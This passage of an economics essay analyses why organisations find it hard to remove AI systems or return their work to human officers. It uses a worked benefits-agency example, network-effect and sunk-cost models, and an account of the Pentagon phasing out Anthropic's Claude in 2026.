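where $r$ is what the product is worth to the buyer by itself, $y^e$ is the number of users the buyer expects, and $v$ is the value of a network of that size. Suppose two suppliers offer identical systems, and everyone expects the first to attract ninety customers and the second ten. Buyers will then pay $v(90) - v(10)$ more for the first system. It sells better as a result, and the forecast can come true. The opposite forecast could have come true just as easily. Katz and Shapiro also assume that each additional user adds less than the one before, so a large network's advantage over a medium-sized one may be small.

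In their model, suppliers with large networks tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society as a whole, while those with small networks tend to favour it. A dominant supplier may therefore have little incentive to make its customers' files work on other systems.

### Ten agencies that would all rather leave

Suppose ten agencies share an AI system. Each gets 6 a year from the system itself, or would get 10 from a human-run process, plus 1 for every other agency using the same option. With all ten on AI, each gets $6 + 9 = 15$. With all ten on the human-run process, each would get $10 + 9 = 19$. They leave one at a time, if at all:

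| Agency | Payoff if it stays | Payoff if it leaves | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to leave | 15 | 10 | −5 |
| Second | 14 | 11 | −3 |
| Third | 13 | 12 | −1 |
| Fourth | 12 | 13 | +1 |
| Fifth | 11 | 14 | +3 |

If $m$ others have already left, an agency gets $10 + m$ by leaving and $15 - m$ by staying, so it gains $2m - 5$ by leaving. This is negative until three have left and positive afterwards. The fourth agency therefore leaves without help, and the rest follow. But no agency wants to be among the first three, so all ten may keep a system they would all like to be rid of.

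Economists call this *excess inertia*. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) traces it to transitions that must be gradual, where the first to switch bear a disproportionate share of the temporary incompatibility. In the example, a ministry can end the lock-in by paying the first three agencies 5, 3 and 1, a total of 9. The ten agencies together then gain 40 a year.

Nine is enough only if the agencies leave in quick succession. If only one can leave each year, the early leavers also need a reason not to go back while they wait for others to follow. The ministry would pay 5 in the first year, 3 to each of two agencies in the second and 1 to each of three in the third, for a total of 14.

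The ministry could credibly promise to top up the payoff of any agency that leaves to 16. Leaving would then be better than staying whatever the others do, because staying never gives an agency more than 15. All ten would leave and get 19 each, so the ministry would never have to pay. A binding order to all ten agencies would have the same result. Where no single body can give that order, the agencies could sign an agreement that takes effect once seven have joined, since seven agencies leaving together would get 16 each from the start. Liebowitz and Margolis argue more generally that ownership and contracts can resolve many network effects.

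These remedies all assume that the ten agencies want the same thing. Suppose one has only simple claims, and gets 12 from AI and 4 from officers. It starts with $12 + 9 = 21$. Once the other nine have left, it can stay alone with 12 or follow them and get 13, so it follows and ends up 8 worse off. Farrell and Saloner point out that stranding users in this way can produce "excess momentum", the opposite error. Here the other nine gain 36 between them, so the move is still worthwhile overall, but it might not be if more agencies had simple claims.

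A *converter*, which lets users of different systems work together, deals with the problem more directly. If officers at the first agency to leave can exchange files with AI users as easily as before, the agency keeps all nine links and gets 19 immediately. If the converter preserves only a fraction $c$ of the value of each link, the agency still leaves when $10 + 9c$ exceeds 15, or when $c$ is above five ninths.

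*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) groups converters with *multi-homing*, the use of several systems at once. The other three paths are uncoordinated adoption, negotiation in a standards body and following a leader, and each has drawbacks. For the benefits agency, a converter could be a program that writes an officer's decision in the file format the agency's neighbours use. The neighbours could then read the decision, but the converter would not help the officer reach it any faster.

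### Interfaces, protocols and agents

File formats once tied many customers to a software supplier, but the language models behind many current AI systems are fairly easy to replace. A customer's software sends text to a model through an interface and receives text back. OpenRouter, an online marketplace, offers hundreds of models through one such interface. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, note that such marketplaces make switching easier and that developers can name a fallback model in advance. Lisk (2026) also finds that OpenRouter's users can switch with relatively little technical difficulty. An agency whose own software uses such an interface could try another supplier's model in an afternoon, though it would still need to test whether the new model decides claims properly.

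Agent protocols extend the same idea to *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, often by using other software. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common way to connect a model to databases and tools. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, from 2025, lets agents pass work to one another. When competing suppliers support the same protocol, a customer can switch suppliers and keep its connections. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief, warns that common standards can also create network effects that favour a few companies, for example when they lead to exclusive bundles.

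Protocols matter more for taking back authority from AI once organisations' systems deal with each other directly. Suppose landlords' AI agents send tenancy records to the benefits agency's system, which requests a missing date and receives it in seconds. Each landlord that automates then makes the agency's automation more useful, and vice versa. This is a direct network effect, like that of the telephone, and an office that answers by letter does not benefit from it.

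Agents generate 80 per cent of the tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) on OpenRouter, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report by an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic. Agent traffic overtook human traffic in February 2026 and has since grown 37-fold. But the total includes agents that write code inside one company as well as those that negotiate with another company's agents. The figure suggests that dealings between systems could spread quickly, but it does not measure how much organisations gain from them.

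### Decisions as training data

A supplier may also improve its system by training it on the decisions it has already made and the corrections people made to them. More customers would then mean more data, a better system and still more customers. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital (2026)* models this loop. In simplified notation, supplier $i$'s stock of useful data, $D_i$, changes according to

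$$\frac{dD_i}{dt} = \eta Q_i - \mu D_i,$$

where $Q_i$ is how much customers use the system, $\eta$ is how much useful data each use yields, and $\mu$ is the rate at which data goes out of date. The stock stops growing at $D_i = \eta Q_i/\mu$.

Suppose a supplier handles two million claims a year, one in a hundred provides a useful lesson, and lessons go out of date at a rate of 50 per cent a year. Its stock levels off at 40,000 lessons. A rival with a quarter of the claims levels off at 10,000. The importance of this gap depends on how much the extra 30,000 lessons improve a system. In the model, the market tips to a single winner only if the feedback is stronger than a threshold, and several suppliers survive if it is weaker.

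Field evidence comes from LinkedIn, which began collecting user data for AI training in August 2024. *The Efficiency Costs of Information Assurance in AI-Enabled Labor Markets (2025)* compares places where the company could use this data with places where it could not. Job matching improved in the first group and got worse in the second. LinkedIn does not publish measures of its algorithm's performance, so the researchers inferred the effect from labour-market outcomes. The result supports the first half of the loop, in which data improves the service, but doesn't show that the improvement is large enough to stop users from leaving.

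*Contested Ground (2025)*, a consultancy's paper on competition in AI, concludes that the powerful data loops of search and social media, where use produces data that improves the product, "seem to be largely absent". The OECD, however, lists them as a risk for suppliers of large models. Both could be right. The loop may be weak for general-purpose models but stronger for a system with a narrow task, such as deciding benefit claims, because few outsiders have comparable records.

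More data does not always mean better data. If few wrongly refused claimants appeal, most wrongful refusals will be recorded as correct decisions, and training the system on these records could reinforce the fault.

An agency can change suppliers more easily if it holds the records of every decision, appeal and correction, because it can pass them to the next supplier. If only the current supplier has them, a rival starts at a large disadvantage.

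### Do customers stay with the leading supplier?

Leading AI models have often lost their lead, which suggests that network effects haven't tied customers firmly to one supplier. Demirer and colleagues found that the leading model on OpenRouter usually held first place for only a few months. The ten most-used models in December 2025 had about 60 per cent of usage, yet none had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point that year. *The ATOM Report (2026)*, a study of openly available models, found that Meta's share of usage among such models fell from a peak of 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero by August.

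It is hard to predict with confidence which supplier will last in such a market, and that weakens the mechanism Katz and Shapiro describe. The market looks less fluid when measured by spending. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure (2026)*, using OpenRouter data up to April 2026, finds that spending-weighted concentration among model makers rose by 72 per cent, roughly equivalent to going from five equal companies to three. Cheap, high-volume work seems to move easily between suppliers, while expensive work has become concentrated among fewer of them. Concentration alone is not evidence of a network effect, however, because customers may simply be paying for better models.

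OpenRouter's users may also be unusually willing to switch, since the marketplace is designed for switching. Larger organisations appear to switch less. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise (2026)* cites survey figures in which only 11 per cent of enterprise teams changed supplier in a year, while 66 per cent moved to a newer model from a supplier they already used. Yet Menlo Ventures estimates that, in a single year, Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on model access rose from 40 to 55 per cent and OpenAI's from 27 to 31 per cent, while Google's fell from 21 to 9 per cent. Shares can change this much with little switching if customers add suppliers or spend new money elsewhere.

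Payment records from Ramp, an American company that manages business spending, show some of this happening. *Anthropic's breakout month*, which Ramp published in February 2026, reported that about 79 per cent of Anthropic's business customers also paid OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI were each losing around 4 per cent of their customers a month. Ramp concluded that firms were adding Anthropic rather than replacing OpenAI with it.

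Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reported that by May, 43 per cent of Anthropic's customers had switched from another supplier, and 52 per cent of firms using Anthropic or OpenAI used both. At the time, 34.4 per cent of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic and 32.3 per cent paid OpenAI. Together, these figures imply that about two thirds of Anthropic's customers still paid OpenAI. One explanation is that some firms had tried the two side by side and then dropped one, though the figures may not cover the same customers.

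A firm that pays two AI suppliers may still rely mainly on one. In Microsoft's records of business customers, Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to 50 per cent in mid-2025. Most of these firms still put over 90 per cent of their usage through a single model, which the researchers interpret as experimentation. Nearly all the widely used models in the data came from OpenAI, so many of these firms were using several models from the same company.

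Individuals seem to move between AI systems even more freely. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed users of AI chat assistants and found that 82 per cent of the 170 who gave complete answers used at least two. The respondents came mostly from online technology communities and had no colleagues' files to convert, so the survey is weak evidence of how easily a benefits agency could switch.

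Some customers do keep using the same model. *State of AI (2026)*, a study of OpenRouter traffic, found that most groups of new users left quickly, but about 40 per cent of those who took up Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, or Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet in May, were still active in the fifth month. The study's explanation is that a model was the first to solve a problem these users had, and they then built their software around it. Having to rebuild that software is a switching cost, and it would exist even if nobody else used the model. A network effect requires that other people's use makes leaving less attractive, and these figures give little evidence of one strong enough to keep customers with a single model supplier.

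### One supplier, or AI in general

All of this evidence is about customers choosing among AI suppliers. The share of Ramp's business customers paying for AI has also grown. It was 50.6 per cent in April 2026, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, and 56.8 per cent in October, according to Kharazian (2026) in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. Firms may be adopting AI simply because it is useful, so the growth does not prove that they are locked in.

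The example of the ten agencies shows how customers can switch suppliers freely and still depend on AI in general. Suppose a rival offers an AI system worth 7 by itself, and both systems follow the same open protocol. An agency that switches keeps its nine links, so the value it gets rises immediately from 15 to 16. It doesn't need to be compensated or ordered to switch, because the protocol has removed the network effect that tied it to its supplier.

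Now suppose the protocol also connects the agencies' original AI system to twenty landlords, banks and employers, each adding 1 to the system's value for every agency. Keeping the system is then worth $6 + 9 + 20 = 35$ to each agency. If the ministry orders all ten agencies back to human officers who cannot use the protocol, each gets 19. The order that solved the original problem now leaves every agency 16 worse off, because the ministry has no power over the twenty outside organisations. The agencies would prefer to stay even if they could all leave together, so this is no longer excess inertia.

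Open protocols can therefore make replacement easier and reclamation harder. The OECD recommends that governments promote interoperability, meaning that different systems can work together, to keep AI markets competitive. How interoperability affects reclamation depends on whether it includes offices run by people. If officers could use the protocol as well as software can, the human-run process would be worth $10 + 9 + 20 = 39$, and the first agency to leave would gain 4.

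But the converter would have to be much better than before. With nine links, it had to preserve about 56 per cent of their value to make leaving worthwhile for the first agency. With twenty-nine, it must preserve more than 86 per cent, because $10 + 29c$ has to exceed 35. Translating an officer's decision into the right format might preserve that much if the landlords and banks can wait two days for the decision, but probably not if they need it within seconds.

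Data feedback and expectations can each favour either a single supplier or AI in general. Data ties the agency to its supplier if only that supplier holds it, but makes AI in general more attractive than officers if the agency can pass it on. Recent changes in which company leads make it hard to predict that one supplier will dominate, but the forecast that most organisations will use some kind of AI does not depend on which company is ahead. A landlord who believes that forecast has good reason to build for machine-to-machine dealings now, and each landlord who does so makes it a little harder for the agency to return to officers.

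## Complementary infrastructure: what is built around the system

Software that a landlord writes to deal with the agency's AI system is a *complement*, meaning it is worth more when used with the system. Most complements are closer to the agency, such as its own data feeds, the habits of its staff and the programs in other departments that read its decisions. These can make a system hard to remove even if no other organisation uses it, so an agency can be stuck with a system without any network effect.

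### How a gauge outlives its railways

Puffert points out that nothing the early nineteenth-century railways built to Stephenson's gauge remains in use. The rails and wheels wore out long ago, and so did many of their successors. The gauge has lasted partly because the parts wore out at different times. A railway that needs new wheels has to buy ones that fit its existing track, and new track has to fit the existing wheels. This is the technical interrelatedness that David found between typewriters and typists.

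Suppose a railway has 100 wagons and replaces four of them a year. Its engineers would prefer a broader gauge, but four broad-gauge wagons could not run on the existing line. The manager therefore makes the sensible choice each year and orders four of the old width. After 25 years the railway has replaced every wagon, but the gauge is unchanged. To change it, the railway would have to convert all its track and wagons at about the same time, including many wagons with years of use left.

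A network effect adds to the problem, since railways that share a gauge can run trains over each other's track. New railways have therefore nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they joined, even when their engineers preferred a different one, and existing railways are reluctant to convert unless their neighbours do too.

An organisation can't simply wait for a system to wear out, because each new part has to fit the parts that are still there.

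### What comes to fit an AI decision system

At the benefits agency, engineers have written programs, together called a *data pipeline*, that collect tax and tenancy records, clean them and convert them into the form the AI system reads. A rival AI system could probably use most of this work after some reformatting. But a human officer needs a readable case file on a screen, and if the agency no longer produces such files, someone will have to rebuild that part.

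Staff also write *prompts*, which tell the model in ordinary language what to do, and link them into *workflows*, or series of automated tasks. They adjust the wording until this particular model handles seasonal wages or shared tenancies correctly. Anyone can copy a prompt to another model in a minute, but the other model may respond differently, so staff have to test every prompt again. Officers may need to read the prompts too, even though they have no use for them as instructions, because a prompt may be the only written record of how the agency treats an unusual case.

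Reviewers who certify a system's security often approve it together with its setting, including where it runs, what data it can reach and who can log in. Replacing the model can mean repeating part of the review, even if nothing else has changed. An agency that returns the work to officers avoids the review of a new model, but it still has to give the officers secure access to the records.

Staff routines, such as checking certain answers twice, are harder to see because no contract lists them. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, studies automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on machines. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that Kahn worries this risk rises slightly just after a change of model. Users will be watching for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes different ones. Decisions could therefore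 get worse for a while, even if the new model is better.

Finally, other software relies on the system's output taking a particular form. Suppose the agency's system gives each decision a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the housing department automatically accepts any decision scoring above 0.9. With the current system, 97 per cent of those decisions are correct. A new supplier's system uses the same scale, but only 90 per cent of its decisions above 0.9 are correct. The housing department's program would run as before, but 10 in 100 of the decisions it accepted would be wrong, up from 3. If officers made the decisions instead, there would be no scores, and the department would have to redesign the procedure.

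These parts age at different rates, so the agency replaces each one to fit those still in use. In the third year it rewrites its data pipeline to suit the existing prompts, and in the fifth it rewrites the prompts to suit the new pipeline. By the tenth year it may have replaced every part, including the model, without ever having a convenient time to abandon the system.

### Counting the connections

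Each program, procedure or approval that depends directly on the system is a connection that someone has to rework when the system goes. If there are $k$ of them and each costs $w$ to rework, removing the system costs

$$R = F + kw,$$

where $F$ covers the work that doesn't depend on the number of connections, such as ending the contract and moving the records. Suppose $F$ is £3 million and $w$ is £500,000. With six connections after one year, revocation costs £6 million. With 24 after six years, it costs £15 million. The increase that changed the director's decision could therefore come entirely from new connections.

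The formula does not include the price of the system. If the supplier cut its charge from £2 a claim to nothing, removal would still cost £15 million. A low price could even make removal more expensive in the long run, because departments will find more uses for a cheap system.

The formula assumes that the work stops at the parts directly attached to the system. Often it spreads. Changing the format of a decision means changing the housing department's program, which may mean changing the report that the program sends to the auditors. If each reworked part forces a change in $q$ others on average, the number of parts to rework is

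$$N = k + kq + kq^2 + \dots = \frac{k}{1-q},$$

as long as $q$ is below 1. With 24 connections and $q = 0.25$, the agency has 32 parts to rework, and the bill is £19 million. With $q = 0.5$ it has 48, and the bill is £27 million.

If $q$ is 1 or more, the work continues until it has reached nearly everything. Changing a railway's gauge comes close to this extreme, since one broad wagon needs broad track, which in turn needs other broad wagons. In software the changes usually stop sooner, because a programmer can write a converter that turns the new system's output into the old format.

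Treating all connections as equal is crude, since one security approval may take longer than rewriting fifty prompts. The director may also not know $k$, because other departments can attach their software to the system without telling anyone.

### Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks

In 2026 the US military had to remove Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, which many military systems had come to depend on. Defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and late that year Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified networks. It obtained a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement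 worth up to $200 million to build AI into the department's work.

Claude's formal role was modest. In March 2026, Kahn described it as more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It ran on top of existing software, summarised information and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. A source told CBS News that its main task was to sift large numbers of intelligence reports. People still made the decisions, but an analyst who reads Claude's summary instead of the reports relies on Claude for much of what she knows. Claude may therefore have had some real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense, though nobody has shown how much.

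The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The court found that Anthropic had no technical means to reach, change or shut down a model the military had already installed. Anthropic later fought the ban in court, but neither the company nor its software could stop the military from removing Claude.

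On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March. Days later the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered commanders to remove the products within 180 days, including from systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence. Contractors also had to stop using the products on defence work. CBS News reported in *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* that Davies would consider exemptions only for critical operations with "no viable alternative".

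Several civilian agencies cut off access within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models within about a week of the president's order. The Department of Health and Human Services told staff to work out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives.

The military took months to remove much the same technology. Its larger number of connections is a plausible reason, but so are its stricter security reviews, its use of Claude in a war with Iran, and its permission to take six months. No published study seems to have compared how hard AI systems are to remove with how many connections they have, so the contrast at most suggests that connections make removal harder.

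### Users who waited

A source close to Palantir, the defence software company that hosted Claude on secure networks, told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. But staff had to disconnect each use of Claude separately, and a new model had to pass security reviews before it could be used on a classified system. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

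Replacing the model in Palantir's Maven Smart System was one of the larger jobs. Maven gives military users intelligence analysis and helps them choose targets. Palantir's Maven-related contracts with US security agencies could be worth more than $1 billion. Developers had built many of Maven's prompts and workflows with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A source told Reuters, in a March report carried by Air Force Times, that Palantir would have to substitute another model and rebuild parts of the software.

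The same report describes users who delayed replacing Claude. Some preferred it to the alternatives, and one contractor complained that Grok, xAI's model, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. A Pentagon technologist said others were slow because they were still creating workflows with Claude. If so, some users were adding connections to Claude during the months when they were meant to be removing them.

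The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move off Claude slowly, hoping that Anthropic and the government would settle. This was reasonable for anyone who expected the ban to end, since switching away and back would mean rebuilding everything twice. Contractors faced a similar choice between committing to OpenAI, Google or xAI and removing Claude in a way that would let them bring it back quickly. Agencies and contractors mostly made these decisions individually, rather than as part of an organised group defending the system.

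Some of the delay came from the chain of command. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that Davies's first memo moved the deadline to 2 September and that a nearly identical one, dated 2 April, moved it to 29 September. The Air Force did not issue its own order, less than a page long, until 21 May.

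The Air Force's research laboratory wrote to contractors on 9 July, asking them to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. Even reporting every use was difficult, because software companies build on one another's services and a contractor may not know that a program it bought sends requests to Claude. An organisation in that position has to find its connections to the system before it can rework them.

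### Later than ordered, sooner than some expected

Forecasts of how long the change would take varied widely. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) reported that, before the ban, people familiar with the dispute thought the military might need three months or longer to get an equally powerful tool back on its classified networks. Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Starting from March 2026, that would mean between March and September 2027.

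The move took less time than Saunders's estimate implied. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90 per cent of the military's classified work had moved to other models. All of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A court in California ruled against the designation in August, but an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in September (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*), and the removal went ahead.

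In early October, the Korean news article *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) reported, citing the BBC, that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. It put the delay at about two months and attributed it to Claude being part of so many systems. But the BBC's report of 5 October came 39 days after Hegseth's original deadline. The Pentagon missed the later deadline in Davies's second memo by less than a week, if it was late at all.

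"Stopped using" may also be slightly too strong. In June the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026) describes this use as an exception to the ban. It seems well established that the department stopped using Claude for ordinary classified work, but it may not have stopped using Anthropic's models entirely.

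The switch went faster than Saunders expected, probably in part because the Pentagon had a head start. In mid-February, before the ban, OpenAI, Google and xAI already supplied models for its unclassified work, and it was negotiating with all three about classified use, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the ban. The president's order must also have helped, since few agencies have one behind them when they change a supplier. And Saunders was describing how long certification could take for a system, not forecasting how long the whole department would need.

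Another possibility is that removing Claude was quicker than replacing everything it did. When an official moves a task from Claude to a spreadsheet, the work takes longer. Michael's 90 per cent could include both workflows that run as well as before and workflows that somebody has abandoned.

Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. But he had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had reason to present the change as a success. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. That official mainly blamed the military's unclassified AI platform, GenAI.mil, which could not connect to an email inbox or run agents that users had built. The comparison is therefore better evidence of missing complements than of the models' quality.

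### From one supplier to several

Michael said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic. He said it was "a whoa moment" for the leadership when he told Hegseth how dependent they were (Fortune, 2026). In May, he explained that connecting a model to classified systems took so much work that he could not simply turn on a few others. He promised that the military would never again depend on a single model, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will 'never again' rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026).

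On 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies for its classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*), and Defense One soon put the number at eight. In June a presidential memorandum told national security agencies to quickly bring in advanced models from multiple suppliers (The White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*). Rand Waldron, a vice president at the cloud company Oracle, said that defence officials wanted to replace Anthropic with four suppliers rather than one. They were also asking cloud companies to make their services easy to connect with one another.

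The benefits agency could do the same on a smaller scale. Suppose it has 24 workflows and wants each one to work with any of four suppliers. Connecting every workflow to every supplier takes $24 \times 4 = 96$ connections. The agency could instead send all requests through a shared *gateway*, a program that forwards each one to whichever model the agency chooses. That takes $24 + 4 = 28$ connections, and dropping a supplier means removing one connection instead of 24.

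There is some evidence that later additions can be quick. A Pentagon official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Google was already a supplier, so this was a much smaller job than replacing Claude. The two cases suggest that an organisation saves a lot of time by having an approved alternative in place before it needs one.

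Even with a gateway, staff still have to test 24 workflows when the agency drops a supplier. The agency could spread this work out by regularly running each workflow on two models. It would then pay for some duplicate processing every month but could leave a supplier more quickly.

Suppliers may also become less interchangeable over time. Michael said the models had different strengths depending on the mission, and Waldron expected different ones to suit coding, data analysis and targeting. If staff choose the best model for each task and tune their prompts to it, the agency could have four suppliers but only one that works for any given decision.

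### Little evidence about reclamation

When the military removed Claude, it mostly replaced it with other AI, moving the work to OpenAI, Google and xAI and expanding its use of AI at the same time. The case is good evidence that a large organisation can change the supplier of a deeply embedded AI system in about seven months if alternatives exist and its leaders insist. It is much weaker evidence of how hard it would be to return the work to people.

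People came closest to taking work back from Claude in some of its smaller tasks. An official told Reuters in March that staff were in some cases searching large sets of data by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel, and called the change wasteful. Nobody has published how many tasks returned to staff, how much longer they took or how many later moved to another model.

The retired admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News in March that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day in the war with Iran. He said the next strike could follow in under four hours, with AI doing analysis that used to take days. If each target takes four hours with AI and two days without it, then at a thousand targets a day, about 167 are in progress at any moment with AI ($1{,}000 \times 4/24$) and 2,000 without it. Without AI, the military would need enough analysts to handle twelve times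 as many open cases, or it would have to consider fewer targets.

Someone who thinks that people should make these judgements may find the second option acceptable or even desirable, but commanders who have planned their operations around a thousand targets a day would have to plan them again. The pace has become a complement, and any of the Pentagon's new suppliers could help to maintain it.

Neither a gateway nor an open protocol would help the benefits agency with this problem. To take the decisions back, the agency would have to redesign all 24 workflows. It might have more by then, because a gateway also makes it easy to add workflows.

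## Sunk investment and the gap between adopting and abandoning

After six years with its AI system, the benefits agency has spent £24 million on setting it up and would have to pay a switching cost to leave. People may cite both sums as reasons to keep the system, but only the switching cost should affect the decision, because the agency pays it only if it leaves. The £24 million is a *sunk cost*, which the agency cannot get back whatever it decides.

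If the agency can spend £6 million on moving to a better system and gain £10 million by ending the wrongful refusals, switching leaves it £4 million better off, whatever the old system cost. A director who keeps the old system to avoid wasting the £24 million already spent on it does not recover that money and also forgoes the £4 million.

A cost can be sunk before anyone has paid it. If the contract requires £1 million a year for three more years whether or not the agency uses the system, those payments, like the original £24 million, should not affect whether the agency keeps it. Past spending can also leave something useful behind, such as clean records that make each decision cheaper. The agency should count that saving, but at its value today, not at what the records cost.

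### Staying because of money already spent

Many people find sunk costs hard to ignore. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked students to imagine that they had bought a $100 ticket for a ski trip to Michigan and a $50 ticket for a trip to Wisconsin, which they expected to enjoy more. Both trips turned out to be on the same weekend, and they could not return or sell either ticket. Since the money was gone either way, they should all have picked Wisconsin, but 33 of the 61 picked Michigan. In a later run of the question, about a third of students chose Michigan, whether or not they had studied economics.

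Another question concerned an airline that could spend its last $1 million of research money on a plane invisible to radar, although a rival already sold a faster and more economical one. When the project was 90 per cent complete, 41 of 48 students said they would finish it. When it was only an employee's suggestion, 10 of 60 said they would start it. Unlike the ski-trip question, this one doesn't isolate the effect of past spending, because a nearly finished plane is also more certain to fly than one that is only an idea.

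Arkes and Blumer also tested real behaviour by selling season tickets for a university theatre at three randomly assigned prices. Over the first five plays, people who paid the full $15 used 4.11 tickets on average, while those with a discount of $2 or $7 used about 3.3. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. The experiment is weak evidence because it included only 54 people, but it suggests that the effect of a past payment can fade within a year.

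Psychologists call the wider pattern *escalation of commitment*, in which people put more into a failing course of action because they chose it. In Barry Staw's classic 1976 experiment, 240 students each played a financial officer with $20 million to split between two divisions of a company. One division had received $10 million five years earlier and had since done either well or badly. Some students had made that first choice, and others had inherited it. Staw found that students gave the most to a failing division when they had chosen it, and explained this as an attempt to justify the earlier decision.

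Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the experiment with 400 people. On average, participants gave the following amounts, in millions of dollars, to the division that had received the first investment:

| | Made the first choice | Inherited the first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Division did well | 11.49 | 9.02 |
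| Division did badly | 8.41 | 6.99 |

People still gave more to a division they had chosen. But they gave less after failure than after success, the opposite of what Staw found. Staw's core claim was that responsibility matters more when the division has failed, and the results did not show this.

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in Economics and Business Review (2021), found no effect of responsibility among 365 Polish speakers, who invested more in whatever was doing well. The researchers had dropped a step in which Staw's students wrote down reasons for their first choice, and this may have weakened any urge to justify it. Another replication attempt, by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt in 2022, had mixed results, according to FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an online record of replications.

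The sunk cost effect may also depend on the choice being hypothetical. In *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022) gave people an investment task with real incentives and found that the more people had already invested, the less likely they were to continue. The usual bias toward continuing reappeared when the researchers used hypothetical scenarios.

A common explanation of the bias is that people hate to look wasteful. *Revisiting the psychology of waste* (Zhu and Feldman, 2025) retested three scenarios about this with 659 people. Two of the results held up, with smaller effects than in the original study, and the third did not.

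Better evidence about organisations comes from company takeovers. In *In Too Deep*, Guenzel studied deals in which the buyer agrees to pay a fixed number of its own shares. If the stock market rises between the agreement and completion, those shares gain value and the buyer pays more for the same business. The increase is largely luck, so it should not affect whether the buyer later sells the business. But among deals from the same year, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of these chance increases cut the rate of later sales by 8 to 9 per cent. Market movements that did not change the price paid had no such effect.

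The takeover effect shrank by 30 to 50 per cent once the chief executive who had made the deal left. If the same holds at the benefits agency, a director who chose the AI system will be somewhat slower to drop it than a successor. The agency could ask somebody else to review the system. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan found conditional support for this remedy in a working organisation.

Escalation therefore makes revocation modestly harder, but the effect does not clearly grow with time. The agency's cumulative spending rises every year, but people's attachment to an old payment seems to fade, and directors leave.

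### Why a sensible agency keeps what it would not adopt

A director who ignores past spending could still have good reason to keep a system that the agency would not adopt today. Economists use the term *hysteresis* for this gap between the conditions that justify adopting something and those that justify abandoning it. The gap arises because adopting and abandoning both cost money. *Hysteresis losses in economics* (2015) gives the example of a firm that pays for market research and a service network to enter a market, cannot recover that money when it leaves, and must then also pay the staff it dismisses.

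Let $x$ be the yearly advantage of AI over human officers, with salaries, errors and everything else included. It is negative when officers would do better. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a payment of 1.10 next year is worth 1 today. If the first payment is due at once and $x$ lasts for ever, it is worth

$$x + \frac{x}{1.1} + \frac{x}{1.1^2} + \dots = \frac{x}{1 - 1/1.1} = 11x.$$

Adopting AI costs 100 and returning to people costs 50. An agency without AI adopts it when $11x$ is more than 100, so when $x$ is above 9.1. An agency with AI abandons it only when $11x$ is less than −50, so when $x$ is below −4.5.

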